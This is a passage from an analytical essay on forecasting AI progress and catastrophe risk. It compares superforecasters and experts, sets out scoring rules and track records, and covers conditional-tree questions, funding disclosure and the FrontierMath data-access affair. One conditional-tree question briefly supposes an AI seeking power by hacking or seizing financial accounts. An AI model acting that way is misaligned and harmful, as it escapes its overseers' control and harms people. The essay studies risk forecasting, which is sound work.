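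Forecasters' general outlook may also affect their estimates. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too. If this comes from a general belief that the world is fragile, a group selected for worrying about one disaster will share an error about all of them.

AI forecasters don't solve this problem. The four models in the Forecasting Research Institute's automated outlook were trained on much of the same public writing, including many of the human estimates they might otherwise help to check.

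### One number or two

A median is useful when forecasters share a broad view of the subject and differ because each has missed something. The tournament came close to this on one question, the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. Historical data exist for that risk, and experts and superforecasters both put it at about 0.004%.

Forecasters' answers on AI seem to reflect two separate views, so a median taken across both groups would depend mostly on how many people the organisers recruited from each. With 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, it would sit close to the superforecasters' own answer. The adversarial collaboration would be even more sensitive to recruitment. If every sceptic gave a lower estimate than every concerned participant, the median would be an answer from whichever group had one extra member. Averaging the collaboration's two final group medians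 gives 10% with the ordinary mean and 1.7% with the geometric mean of odds, and neither number describes what a typical member of either group believes.

Someone who needs a single probability to act on, and who trusts the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts equally, could reasonably average their figures of 0.38% and 3% to get 1.7%. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the groups, since very little research shows whether anyone can forecast such unlikely events, and the groups could both be wrong in the same direction. He recommends working through the decision with each group's figures to see whether the answer changes. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this when weighing the benefits of faster science against the dangers, and many of its results depend on which group is right.

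The disagreement matters for only some decisions. Both groups in the tournament gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. Either group's estimate would also justify the $10 billion safety programme in the invented example from the discussion of base rates. The $10 trillion halt to AI development needs a risk above 10%, so the experts' 12% would justify it but the superforecasters' 2.13% wouldn't. The average of the two, 7%, is too low to justify the halt, and a reader who saw only that average wouldn't know that the experts' estimate was high enough.

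## Track records and calibration

One way to choose between the tournament's experts and its superforecasters is to see which group has been right more often. Nobody can score their estimates of extinction by 2100, but both groups also answered questions with much earlier deadlines, and people have since scored several other sets of AI forecasts. Most of these forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve, but it is less clear what that implies about catastrophe.

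### Scoring one surprise

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament's superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and its domain experts 8.6%. The table shows the Brier score (lower is better) and log score (higher is better) for both forecasts, along with the scores they would have received if AI had not reached that level.

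| Forecast | Brier, AI succeeds | Brier, AI fails | Log, AI succeeds | Log, AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 | −3.77 | −0.02 |
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 | −2.45 | −0.09 |
| Know-nothing guess, 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have beaten both groups, but would do very badly over a long series of questions about unlikely events, because most of those events don't happen.

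The two groups' log scores differ by 1.32, the natural logarithm of 3.7, which is the ratio of 8.6 to 2.3. The result therefore favours the experts by 3.7 to 1, and a reader who trusted both groups equally beforehand should now favour the experts by about 79 to 21. If each group gave other events the same probability it gave this one, and none of them happened, the superforecasters would catch up after only about 20 questions under the log rule, or 17 under the Brier rule.

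Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the log rule for forecasts of catastrophe. One reason is that it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls something impossible and then sees it happen, whereas a forecaster can recover from the worst possible Brier score. (They also use a version of the Brier score that is twice as large, so it is worth checking the formula before comparing scores from different publications.)

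### Predictions made before 2012

The best-known study of older AI forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong (not the Armstrong of the forecasting principles) and Kaj Sotala. They used a database of 95 predictions, by experts and non-experts, of when AI would arrive. The most common prediction was that it would take another 15 to 25 years. They concluded that the experts' predictions contradicted each other and looked just like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed.

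Part of that conclusion was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding about experts and non-experts to a spreadsheet mistake. Sotala (2016), in a reply with the same title, agreed and explained that a misunderstanding of how he had coded the data had slipped into the paper. Grace could find the mistake only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a corrected version with 65 predictions, which drops entries that weren't about general AI and adds some missing ones. The corrections moved the average predicted date from 2040 to 2046.

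Even the corrected dataset consists of public statements, and the people who make them aren't typical. AI Impacts suspects a bias towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It still considers such predictions "potentially fairly informative".

Forecasters have often put AI about 20 years away. A new forecast of that length could still be right, but if someone predicts AI "in 20 years" every year, at most one of those forecasts can be right. Two of the main current estimates fit the pattern, while the AI Futures Project's estimate of 2027 does not. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents put high-level machine intelligence 24 years away, and in 2026 LEAP's experts put AGI 24 years away, on the condition that it arrives this century.

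### Two tournaments and their opposite errors

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament with prize money for forecasting AI progress on Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) looked at which percentile of the combined forecast each answer fell at. If the forecasts were well calibrated, a tenth of the answers should fall below the 10th percentile, half below the 50th, and so on.

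Prieto found no evidence of overall bias across the 69 questions because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Forecasters can therefore appear well calibrated overall while being consistently wrong about the topic a reader cares about.

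The forecasters were also too confident when they overestimated. In those cases, the true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than it fell between the 10th and the 50th. With good calibration, it would fall below the 10th percentile in only a fifth of them. The combined forecasts did only a little better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely, and their average score was well below Metaculus's average for questions with numerical answers.

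Some of the questions may not have measured AI progress very well. Several concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations rather than AI.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about a wider range of subjects. Its 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 cover climate technology and weapons as well as AI. These are the probabilities that its participants had given to four AI results:

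| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the ratios from the four rows gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this overstates the evidence because the rows aren't independent. AI in general improved faster than expected, so anyone who misjudged the overall pace would miss all four. The true ratio is somewhere between that of a single question and 65 to 1, probably closer to the low end.

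The experts were more accurate on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air by a factor of 32, and the experts by a factor of 60. Superforecasters seem to have expected less change than experts in both fields, which made their forecasts worse on AI but better on climate technology.

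Individual participants of either kind easily beat educated members of the public but not two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even the median forecast was only slightly more accurate than the no-change rule and no more accurate than the trend rule.

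### Good forecasts of benchmarks, poor forecasts of revenue

The no-change rule would have failed badly in the next test. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to forecast the coming year, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the 421 participants as mostly junior. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

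| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

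(The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model, whose results became known while the survey was open. Some people forecast from older, lower scores.)

The median forecast was closer to the actual result than the starting score was on all five benchmarks. On Cybench it was 20 points too low, partly because many participants thought AI companies wouldn't want to publish evidence that their models were good at hacking.

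Participants' revenue forecasts were much less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, but many participants assumed it would only double or triple, so even the correct starting figure would have led them to forecast no more than about $19 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

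The forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to support much of a conclusion. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework during the year, so that forecast could not be scored.

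This survey is probably the nearest thing to a track record for people who worry about AI catastrophe. As a group, they forecast a year of benchmark scores well, but they did less well on questions about AI's effects on the world, which are closer to the subject of catastrophe.

### Forecasters who graded themselves

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra chose five kinds of task. For each, she named something AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and something harder with about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she reported how the ten forecasts stood on 13 August:

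| Kind of task | 80% forecast | Status | 20% forecast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Nowhere near |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film of festival standard | Not yet |
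| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as a named favourite | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

Cotra's table doesn't really support her conclusion that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She gave five of the ten forecasts an 80% chance and the other five a 20% chance, so if her probabilities were right, about five should come true by the end of the year. Three or four had done so with four and a half months left, which is roughly on schedule. Ten forecasts are also too few to test anyone's calibration. If five independent events each have an 80% chance of happening, there is still about a one-in-four chance that no more than three will.

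The scoring took a lot of judgment. Cotra used two AI models, Fable and Sol, for much of it, and they gave different answers on whether AI had already organised a child's party somewhere without anyone documenting it. On the journal paper forecast, AI had already found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted it could explain the results well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra counted the forecast as beaten "in spirit" because she had been thinking mostly about the mathematics.

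In October 2026, Benjamin Todd graded predictions from a wider range of people. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to expect whatever company leaders predicted for the next six months to take six to 18 months.

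Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd also expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year before that deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only a quarter of the superforecasters on its panel expected AI to score 60% or more on the test's hard problems by 2030.

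Todd attributes these errors partly to a change in the trend. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new rates.

Both reviews came before the end of 2026, when many of the forecasts were due. Early scoring finds underestimates before overestimates, because a forecast of 32% by December is plainly too low once AI reaches 94% in September, but a forecast that was too high can't be shown wrong until the deadline. For example, Todd's own median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Todd also chose which forecasts to review, and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. I doubt that either problem reverses the conclusion, given the size of the misses on mathematics and programming, but a fair tally would require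 choosing the forecasts in advance and waiting for the deadlines.

Some forecasters expected faster AI progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

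### From benchmarks to catastrophe

The tournament's experts gave higher probabilities than its superforecasters to both rapid AI progress and extinction. The experts' forecasts of progress were more accurate, but this gives little reason to trust them more on extinction, because faster progress accounts for only a small part of that disagreement. When the organisers told both groups to assume AGI by 2070, the experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 was still six times the superforecasters'. The rest of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do and how people would respond, which benchmark results do little to settle.

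The tournament's near-zero correlations between short-range accuracy and views on long-term risk don't rule out a real connection. Each person answered only some of the short-range questions, so the accuracy scores contain a lot of luck. If luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in the scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as only 0.2. More resolved questions would reduce the effect of luck, and another batch is due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

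The AI Digest survey had a similar result to the tournament. Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of benchmark results therefore couldn't show which group's timelines were better. Such results are probably even less useful for judging extinction forecasts, because extinction is much less closely related to benchmarks than timelines are.

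General forecasting skill doesn't reliably carry over to forecasting AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best automated forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions. Yet in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Alexander also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else does.

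We know even less about how forecasting skill declines as forecasts look further ahead. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead, which is encouraging but isn't evidence about forecasts for 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's graph of accuracy falling over longer periods is a guess, and they say nobody knows how fast the decline is. They expect the most useful forecasters to be people who notice changes early and adjust, rather than people who can see decades ahead.

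### How many quiet years it would take

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 3% chance. Every time a disaster fails to happen, the evidence favours the lower forecast by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. After $n$ independent non-events, the total is

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.97}\right)^n$$

The likelihood ratio favouring the lower forecast reaches 10 to 1 after $n=\ln 10/\ln(0.99/0.97)$ non-events, which is about 113. A single disaster favours the higher forecast by 3 to 1, and 54 non-events cancel that out.

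Even 113 questions would often not be enough. The chance that none of the 113 disasters happens is 32% if the 1% forecaster is right and 3.2% if the 3% forecaster is right. Because disasters would occasionally happen even if the 1% forecaster is right, it would take roughly 250 questions on average to reach 10 to 1 in that forecaster's favour.

The same calculation works for the pairs of estimates that people have actually published:

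| Pair of forecasts | Non-events needed for 10 to 1 | Non-events needed to cancel one event |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | 113 | 54 |
| 0.38% and 3% (tournament superforecasters and AI experts, extinction) | 87 | 78 |
| 0.12% and 20% (two sides of the adversarial collaboration) | 11 | 24 |

The gap between the two sides' forecasts in the adversarial collaboration is so wide that 11 non-events would be fairly convincing evidence for the sceptics. But each forecast covers most of a century, and we can observe only one such period. Both sides put nearly all of the risk in a future with much more capable AI, so they gave similar, very low probabilities to a catastrophe in the years that have already passed. Those years therefore don't count as extra non-events in the sceptics' favour.

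### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecaster who warns of a disaster usually hopes that someone will prevent it. If the warning helps people do so, the forecast can look wrong because the disaster didn't happen.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance if governments do nothing and a 2% chance if they act. At first they have a 10% chance of acting, so the overall risk is about 18%. A forecaster publishes this figure, which raises the chance of action to 80% and cuts the risk to 5.6%. If no catastrophe follows, as is likely, the forecaster's 18% gets a worse score than a rival's 1%, even though the 18% was correct when published and the warning removed more than two-thirds of the risk.

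A forecaster whose warning was mistaken can also claim afterwards that preventive action averted the catastrophe. That explanation should count only if the forecaster published two probabilities in advance, one with the preventive action and one without, and said exactly what would count as acting. If the forecaster gave a 20% chance of catastrophe without action, governments do nothing, and no catastrophe occurs, the forecaster has to accept the scoring penalty for that 20%.

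Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose judging policies by the difference between two such probabilities, which is 18 percentage points here. Only one of the two can resolve, because governments either act or don't. To score the other, they suggest having separate teams predict each other's answers, as in the tournament's reciprocal scoring, but they admit that the teams might agree because they make the same mistake.

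Conditional forecasts can also mislead about whether the action works. As Alexander points out, if voters throw out a government because the economy is bad, the economy may stay bad under the next one without the election having caused it. The same thing could happen with AI:

- Imagine that AI is equally likely to look dangerous or safe. Catastrophe has a 20% chance in the first case and 1% in the second, and halting development halves the risk in both.
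- Governments halt development 90% of the time if AI looks dangerous and 10% of the time if it looks safe.
- The chance of catastrophe is then 9% after a halt and 3% without one, although halting always helps.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock ask forecasters to imagine a policy starting immediately, whatever the circumstances. This gives policymakers the comparison they need, but it makes the forecast impossible to score.

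Some people want to change the scoring so that underestimating the risk of a catastrophe is penalized more than overestimating it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock oppose this because it would reward forecasters for exaggerating. If officials ignore risks below 1%, the three researchers would rather educate the officials than inflate the forecasts. I think they are right. A government can decide to spend heavily on a 2% risk because the outcome would be so bad, but it can't decide sensibly if a forecaster has already raised the 2% to 10% for the same reason.

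### Looking for earlier questions

A conditional tree is a branching series of early events that should change people's answers to the distant question, like the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration. One example from Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock starts with whether AI will do well on a programming test by 2030, then moves to whether the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045, and ends with whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. They contrast it with a useless tree that starts with whether the Red Sox will win the World Series.

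A good early question is informative and has a reasonably uncertain answer. For example, someone who gives extinction a 2% chance might think that a warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing by 2030, and that it would raise their estimate to 11% if it appeared and lower it to 1% if it didn't. The weighted average is still 2%, as it should be ($0.1\times 11\%+0.9\times 1\%$), and the estimate would move by 1.8 percentage points on average. A more dramatic sign that would raise the estimate to 50%, but has only a 0.1% chance of appearing, would move the estimate by only about 0.1 points on average.

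McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, applied the method to AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with clear resolution criteria. One asks whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI worth more than $5 million because it has been seeking power, for example by hacking or taking control of financial accounts.

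Eight superforecasters then said how likely each event was and how it would change their minds. For comparison, they did the same for the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Of the 13 interview questions in the comparison, nine were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

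The most useful question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and society responding badly, provided 6.3% of the information that a perfect question would, compared with 0.3% for the best of the platforms' questions. The superforecasters found questions about concrete harm the most useful. The experts also valued questions about whether researchers had managed to make AI pursue the goals people intend. The sample was tiny. All the experts were worried about AI while the superforecasters were mostly sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of being worried.

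Questions that resolve early can separate forecasters much faster than a series of non-events. If a sceptic gives a warning sign a 1% chance by 2030 and a worried forecaster gives it 30%, its appearance would favour the worried forecaster by 30 to 1, while its absence would favour the sceptic by only about 1.4 to 1. Either result would test their beliefs about the sign, but not about how often such a sign leads to extinction. The first questions resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest also checking from then on whether the forecasters change their estimates by as much as they said they would.

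## Disclosure of methods, revisions and interests

To meet the disclosure standard, forecasters publish their method and data, earlier versions of the forecast, who paid for it, and what they stand to gain from the answer. Readers will need the earlier versions to check in 2030 whether forecasters changed their minds as promised. Evidence links some of these disclosures to accuracy, while others only let someone else check the work.

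### What disclosure is known to improve

Armstrong claims strong empirical support for only one of the disclosure principles on his 2001 list, which is to describe the biases that might affect the forecasters. The evidence comes from government revenue forecasts, political polls and forecasts about deregulation. He cites received wisdom for fully disclosing methods and for recording who changed a forecast, when and why, and common sense for making the data easy to access.

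Armstrong and colleagues report that one study found a correlation of 0.51 between how fully election pollsters described their methods, including weaknesses, and how accurate their polls were. This correlation accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Careful pollsters probably run better polls and write better reports, so the correlation doesn't show that publishing a method improves a poll.

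The main argument for disclosure is that it lets other people find mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues cite a researcher who found errors in the formula for a standard forecasting method in 23 books and articles, most of them peer-reviewed. Grace's correction of Armstrong and Sotala's study and titotal's critique of *AI 2027* also depended on published data or code.

Holding forecasters accountable for their methods may help less than holding them accountable for their accuracy. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, their methods, both or neither. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for methods, by about as much as forecasters gained from working in teams. This is a problem for forecasts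 about 2100, because nobody can hold the forecasters accountable for their accuracy.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally don't discount an adviser's opinion enough even when they know about the conflict. Some advisers exaggerated more after disclosing it, partly because they felt entitled to. Disclosure worked better in other experiments, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of those made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. So a reader who finds a funding note under a forecast still has to work out whether the forecast is biased.

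### Four estimates an auditor might try to reconstruct

The code for Davidson's model of AI takeoff is public, so anyone can rerun it with different inputs, as Crox did, and see how the date moves. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), an engineer on the project recalled that Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021, then spent a year adding features, responding to feedback and testing it. An auditor can't tell from the finished code what date the spreadsheet gave or whose feedback changed it.

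An auditor can read the exact questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, compare the groups who saw different wordings, and combine the answers by another rule, as Adamczewski did. Another outside analysis, *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, reports that Grace originally meant "task" to be broad enough to include a whole occupation. On that reading, machines should master every task slightly later than every occupation, but respondents expected them to master every task 69 years earlier. An auditor can't tell from the published answers what most respondents took "task" to mean.

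Metaculus keeps a history of its combined forecasts, so an auditor can look up what the crowd believed on a given day. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of this kind for general AI have moved from about 50 years away to about five. The history shows when the forecasts moved, but not how much of the change came from people changing their minds and how much from new people joining. It also doesn't show what any forecaster would gain from an early date.

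When an executive gives only a number, an auditor may be unable to establish even what was forecast. Dario Amodei's 25%, for example, is the probability of catastrophe in one account and of extinction in another, which might reflect a revision or a misquotation. The auditor has no calculation to rerun and can be sure only of Amodei's interest, since he runs a company that raises money to build AI.

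### Who gains from which number

Armstrong and colleagues give forecasts meant to raise money for a risky venture as one of their standard examples of deliberate bias. They also show how large errors can be when forecasters want a project to go ahead. Across 62 large rail projects, the median forecast of first-year demand was 96% too high. Warning people about their optimism may not eliminate it. In a study of drug sales, experts raised a statistical model's forecast 57% of the time, and still did so 54% of the time after learning about their bias.

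AI executives also have a motive to predict that AGI will come early, because an early date is a reason to invest now. But they see new systems before anyone outside the company does. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, counts them among the people who have been most right about recent progress, though too optimistic. It is less clear whether their interests push their estimates of risk up or down. Saying the product might kill everyone could frighten customers and invite regulation, or it could impress investors with how powerful the product is.

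Organisations that study AI risk often depend on donors who think the risk is serious. Epoch AI, whose data many timeline models use, discloses more about its funding and interests than most forecasters do. Its *Our funding* lists about $48 million since 2022 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), about 96% of the donations for which it gives an amount. Epoch AI has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and two investment firms, and it keeps some of its own money in AI and chip stocks. It doesn't list the value of its commercial contracts, so readers can't compare them with the donations.

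Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but their own review shows how hard that is. They disclose that models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, and the people they thank for feedback include Cotra, Kokotajlo and Narayanan, whose work they discuss.

Critics of the estimates also have interests at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued prominently that AI is a "normal technology", and a sudden leap in its capabilities would embarrass them. Good Judgment's business depends on human forecasters, whom AI may replace. Yudkowsky accuses Open Philanthropy of having held badly mistaken beliefs about AI, and says those beliefs affected whether it would fund his institute.

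### Optimists who become experts

Bias can also arise without any financial interest, if optimists are likelier to become AI researchers. AI Impacts looked for signs of this in its collection of public predictions, and the medians in AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* are far apart:

| Who made the prediction | Statements since 2000 | Median year for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
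| Researchers working on AGI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

The first and last rows are based on only six statements each, but the 18-year gap between the two groups of researchers is harder to dismiss. According to AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher.

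Publication also filters out some predictions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives a hypothetical example in which ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The median of the published predictions will therefore be in the 2020s, although the median of all ten writers' beliefs is around 2050.

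AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* concludes that predictions by AI researchers were probably too early, by something like decades. It concedes that the AGI researchers may have known more, which now looks much more likely. Their forecast of 2033 is close to the current Metaculus forecast of 2030, while hardly anyone who follows the field would defend 2101. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, adding twenty years to correct for optimism will have made a good forecast less accurate.

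### Why a motive doesn't refute a number

A reader can discount an interested forecaster without assuming that the opposite is true. Suppose the reader gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, and then someone announces that it is coming by then:

- An independent analyst would make the announcement 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The reader should move to 72%.
- An executive who is raising money would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The reader should move to 39%.
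- An executive who would make it whatever the truth gives the reader no information, so the estimate stays at 30%.

These percentages are invented, but even the least trustworthy speaker gives the reader no reason to go below 30%. By the same reasoning, a forecast against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight; for example, an executive who tells investors that AGI is decades away probably believes it.

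A speaker's motives matter most when the method is hidden, because the reader then has to rely on trust. When a model is published, the reader can check its inputs directly. Crox, for example, replaced a growth rate in Davidson's model without needing to know what Davidson hoped to find. Knowing a modeller's interests still helps the reader decide which inputs to check first, especially those the modeller chose by judgment.

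### The FrontierMath affair

Forecasters also need to know who controls the measurements they use. Todd and the participants in the AI Digest survey made forecasts about FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch AI needed the company's permission to say so, which it received shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support in a footnote to the fifth update of its paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI said that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2.0%.

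Readers still didn't know that OpenAI could see most of the answers. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Epoch AI had made its contractors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems to anyone, but many didn't know about OpenAI's role. The reaction was angry, as shown by the headline of Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

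Epoch AI then set out the facts in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had access to the solutions to all but a set of 50. Epoch AI was still finalising that set in January, so it can't have been a finished check on the December score. Epoch AI also admitted that its contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. (Sarma and colleagues write that the funding and the access both became public on the day of the o3 announcement. By Epoch AI's account, only the funding did.)

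None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, and Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said the two organisations had a verbal agreement that it wouldn't. But anyone who extrapolated from the jump to 25% in December couldn't allow for that possibility, because they didn't know OpenAI had the answers. The damage to forecasts seems to have been small, since the AI Digest participants' median forecast for the end of 2025 was within a point of the result.

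Epoch AI has since promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start, and it lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 work with OpenAI. Other measurements have similar problems. Sarma and colleagues describe how the Llama 4 model Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the version people could download. They also point out that the best evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research is in company records that outsiders can't see. Forecasters mostly have to rely on reports from employees, who have reasons to exaggerate.

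### Pressure to give a respectable number

Some critics suspect that forecasters adjusted their estimates to avoid sounding absurd. Around 2020, Open Philanthropy's best-known reports put transformative AI about 30 years away and the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky argues that the foundation reached such beliefs through bad reasoning, promoted them over saner ones and let them determine who got funding. He asked people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong.

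The replies contain evidence for both sides. One person remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which about two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but didn't want this known. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. Their reason was strategic, but keeping quiet would distort the public record in the same direction as keeping quiet out of embarrassment. On the other side, a researcher whose group had a grant from Open Philanthropy recalled asking a staff member there for an opinion and being refused because the foundation didn't want grantees to copy its views.

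The timing of Davidson's report also counts against the accusation. The report implied earlier dates than Cotra's and came out about two months after the release of ChatGPT had made such dates more respectable. If Open Philanthropy had been holding it back until then, it would have changed its policy remarkably quickly. The engineer who worked on the report says it was basically finished well before ChatGPT appeared, but this is a recollection from someone involved, and the dated spreadsheet would be better evidence.

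Cotra rounded down the rate of algorithmic progress but otherwise had little choice about it, because only one study of it existed. She had more freedom elsewhere in the model. When she later moved her forecast to an earlier date, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. She and Carlsmith both revised their estimates in the same direction as opinion around them, which could be due to social pressure or to people learning from the same events and arguments.

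The pressure may also change direction over time. A forecaster in 2020 might have been embarrassed to give an estimate of 2030, while a forecaster at an AI safety organisation today might find it harder to give one of 2070.

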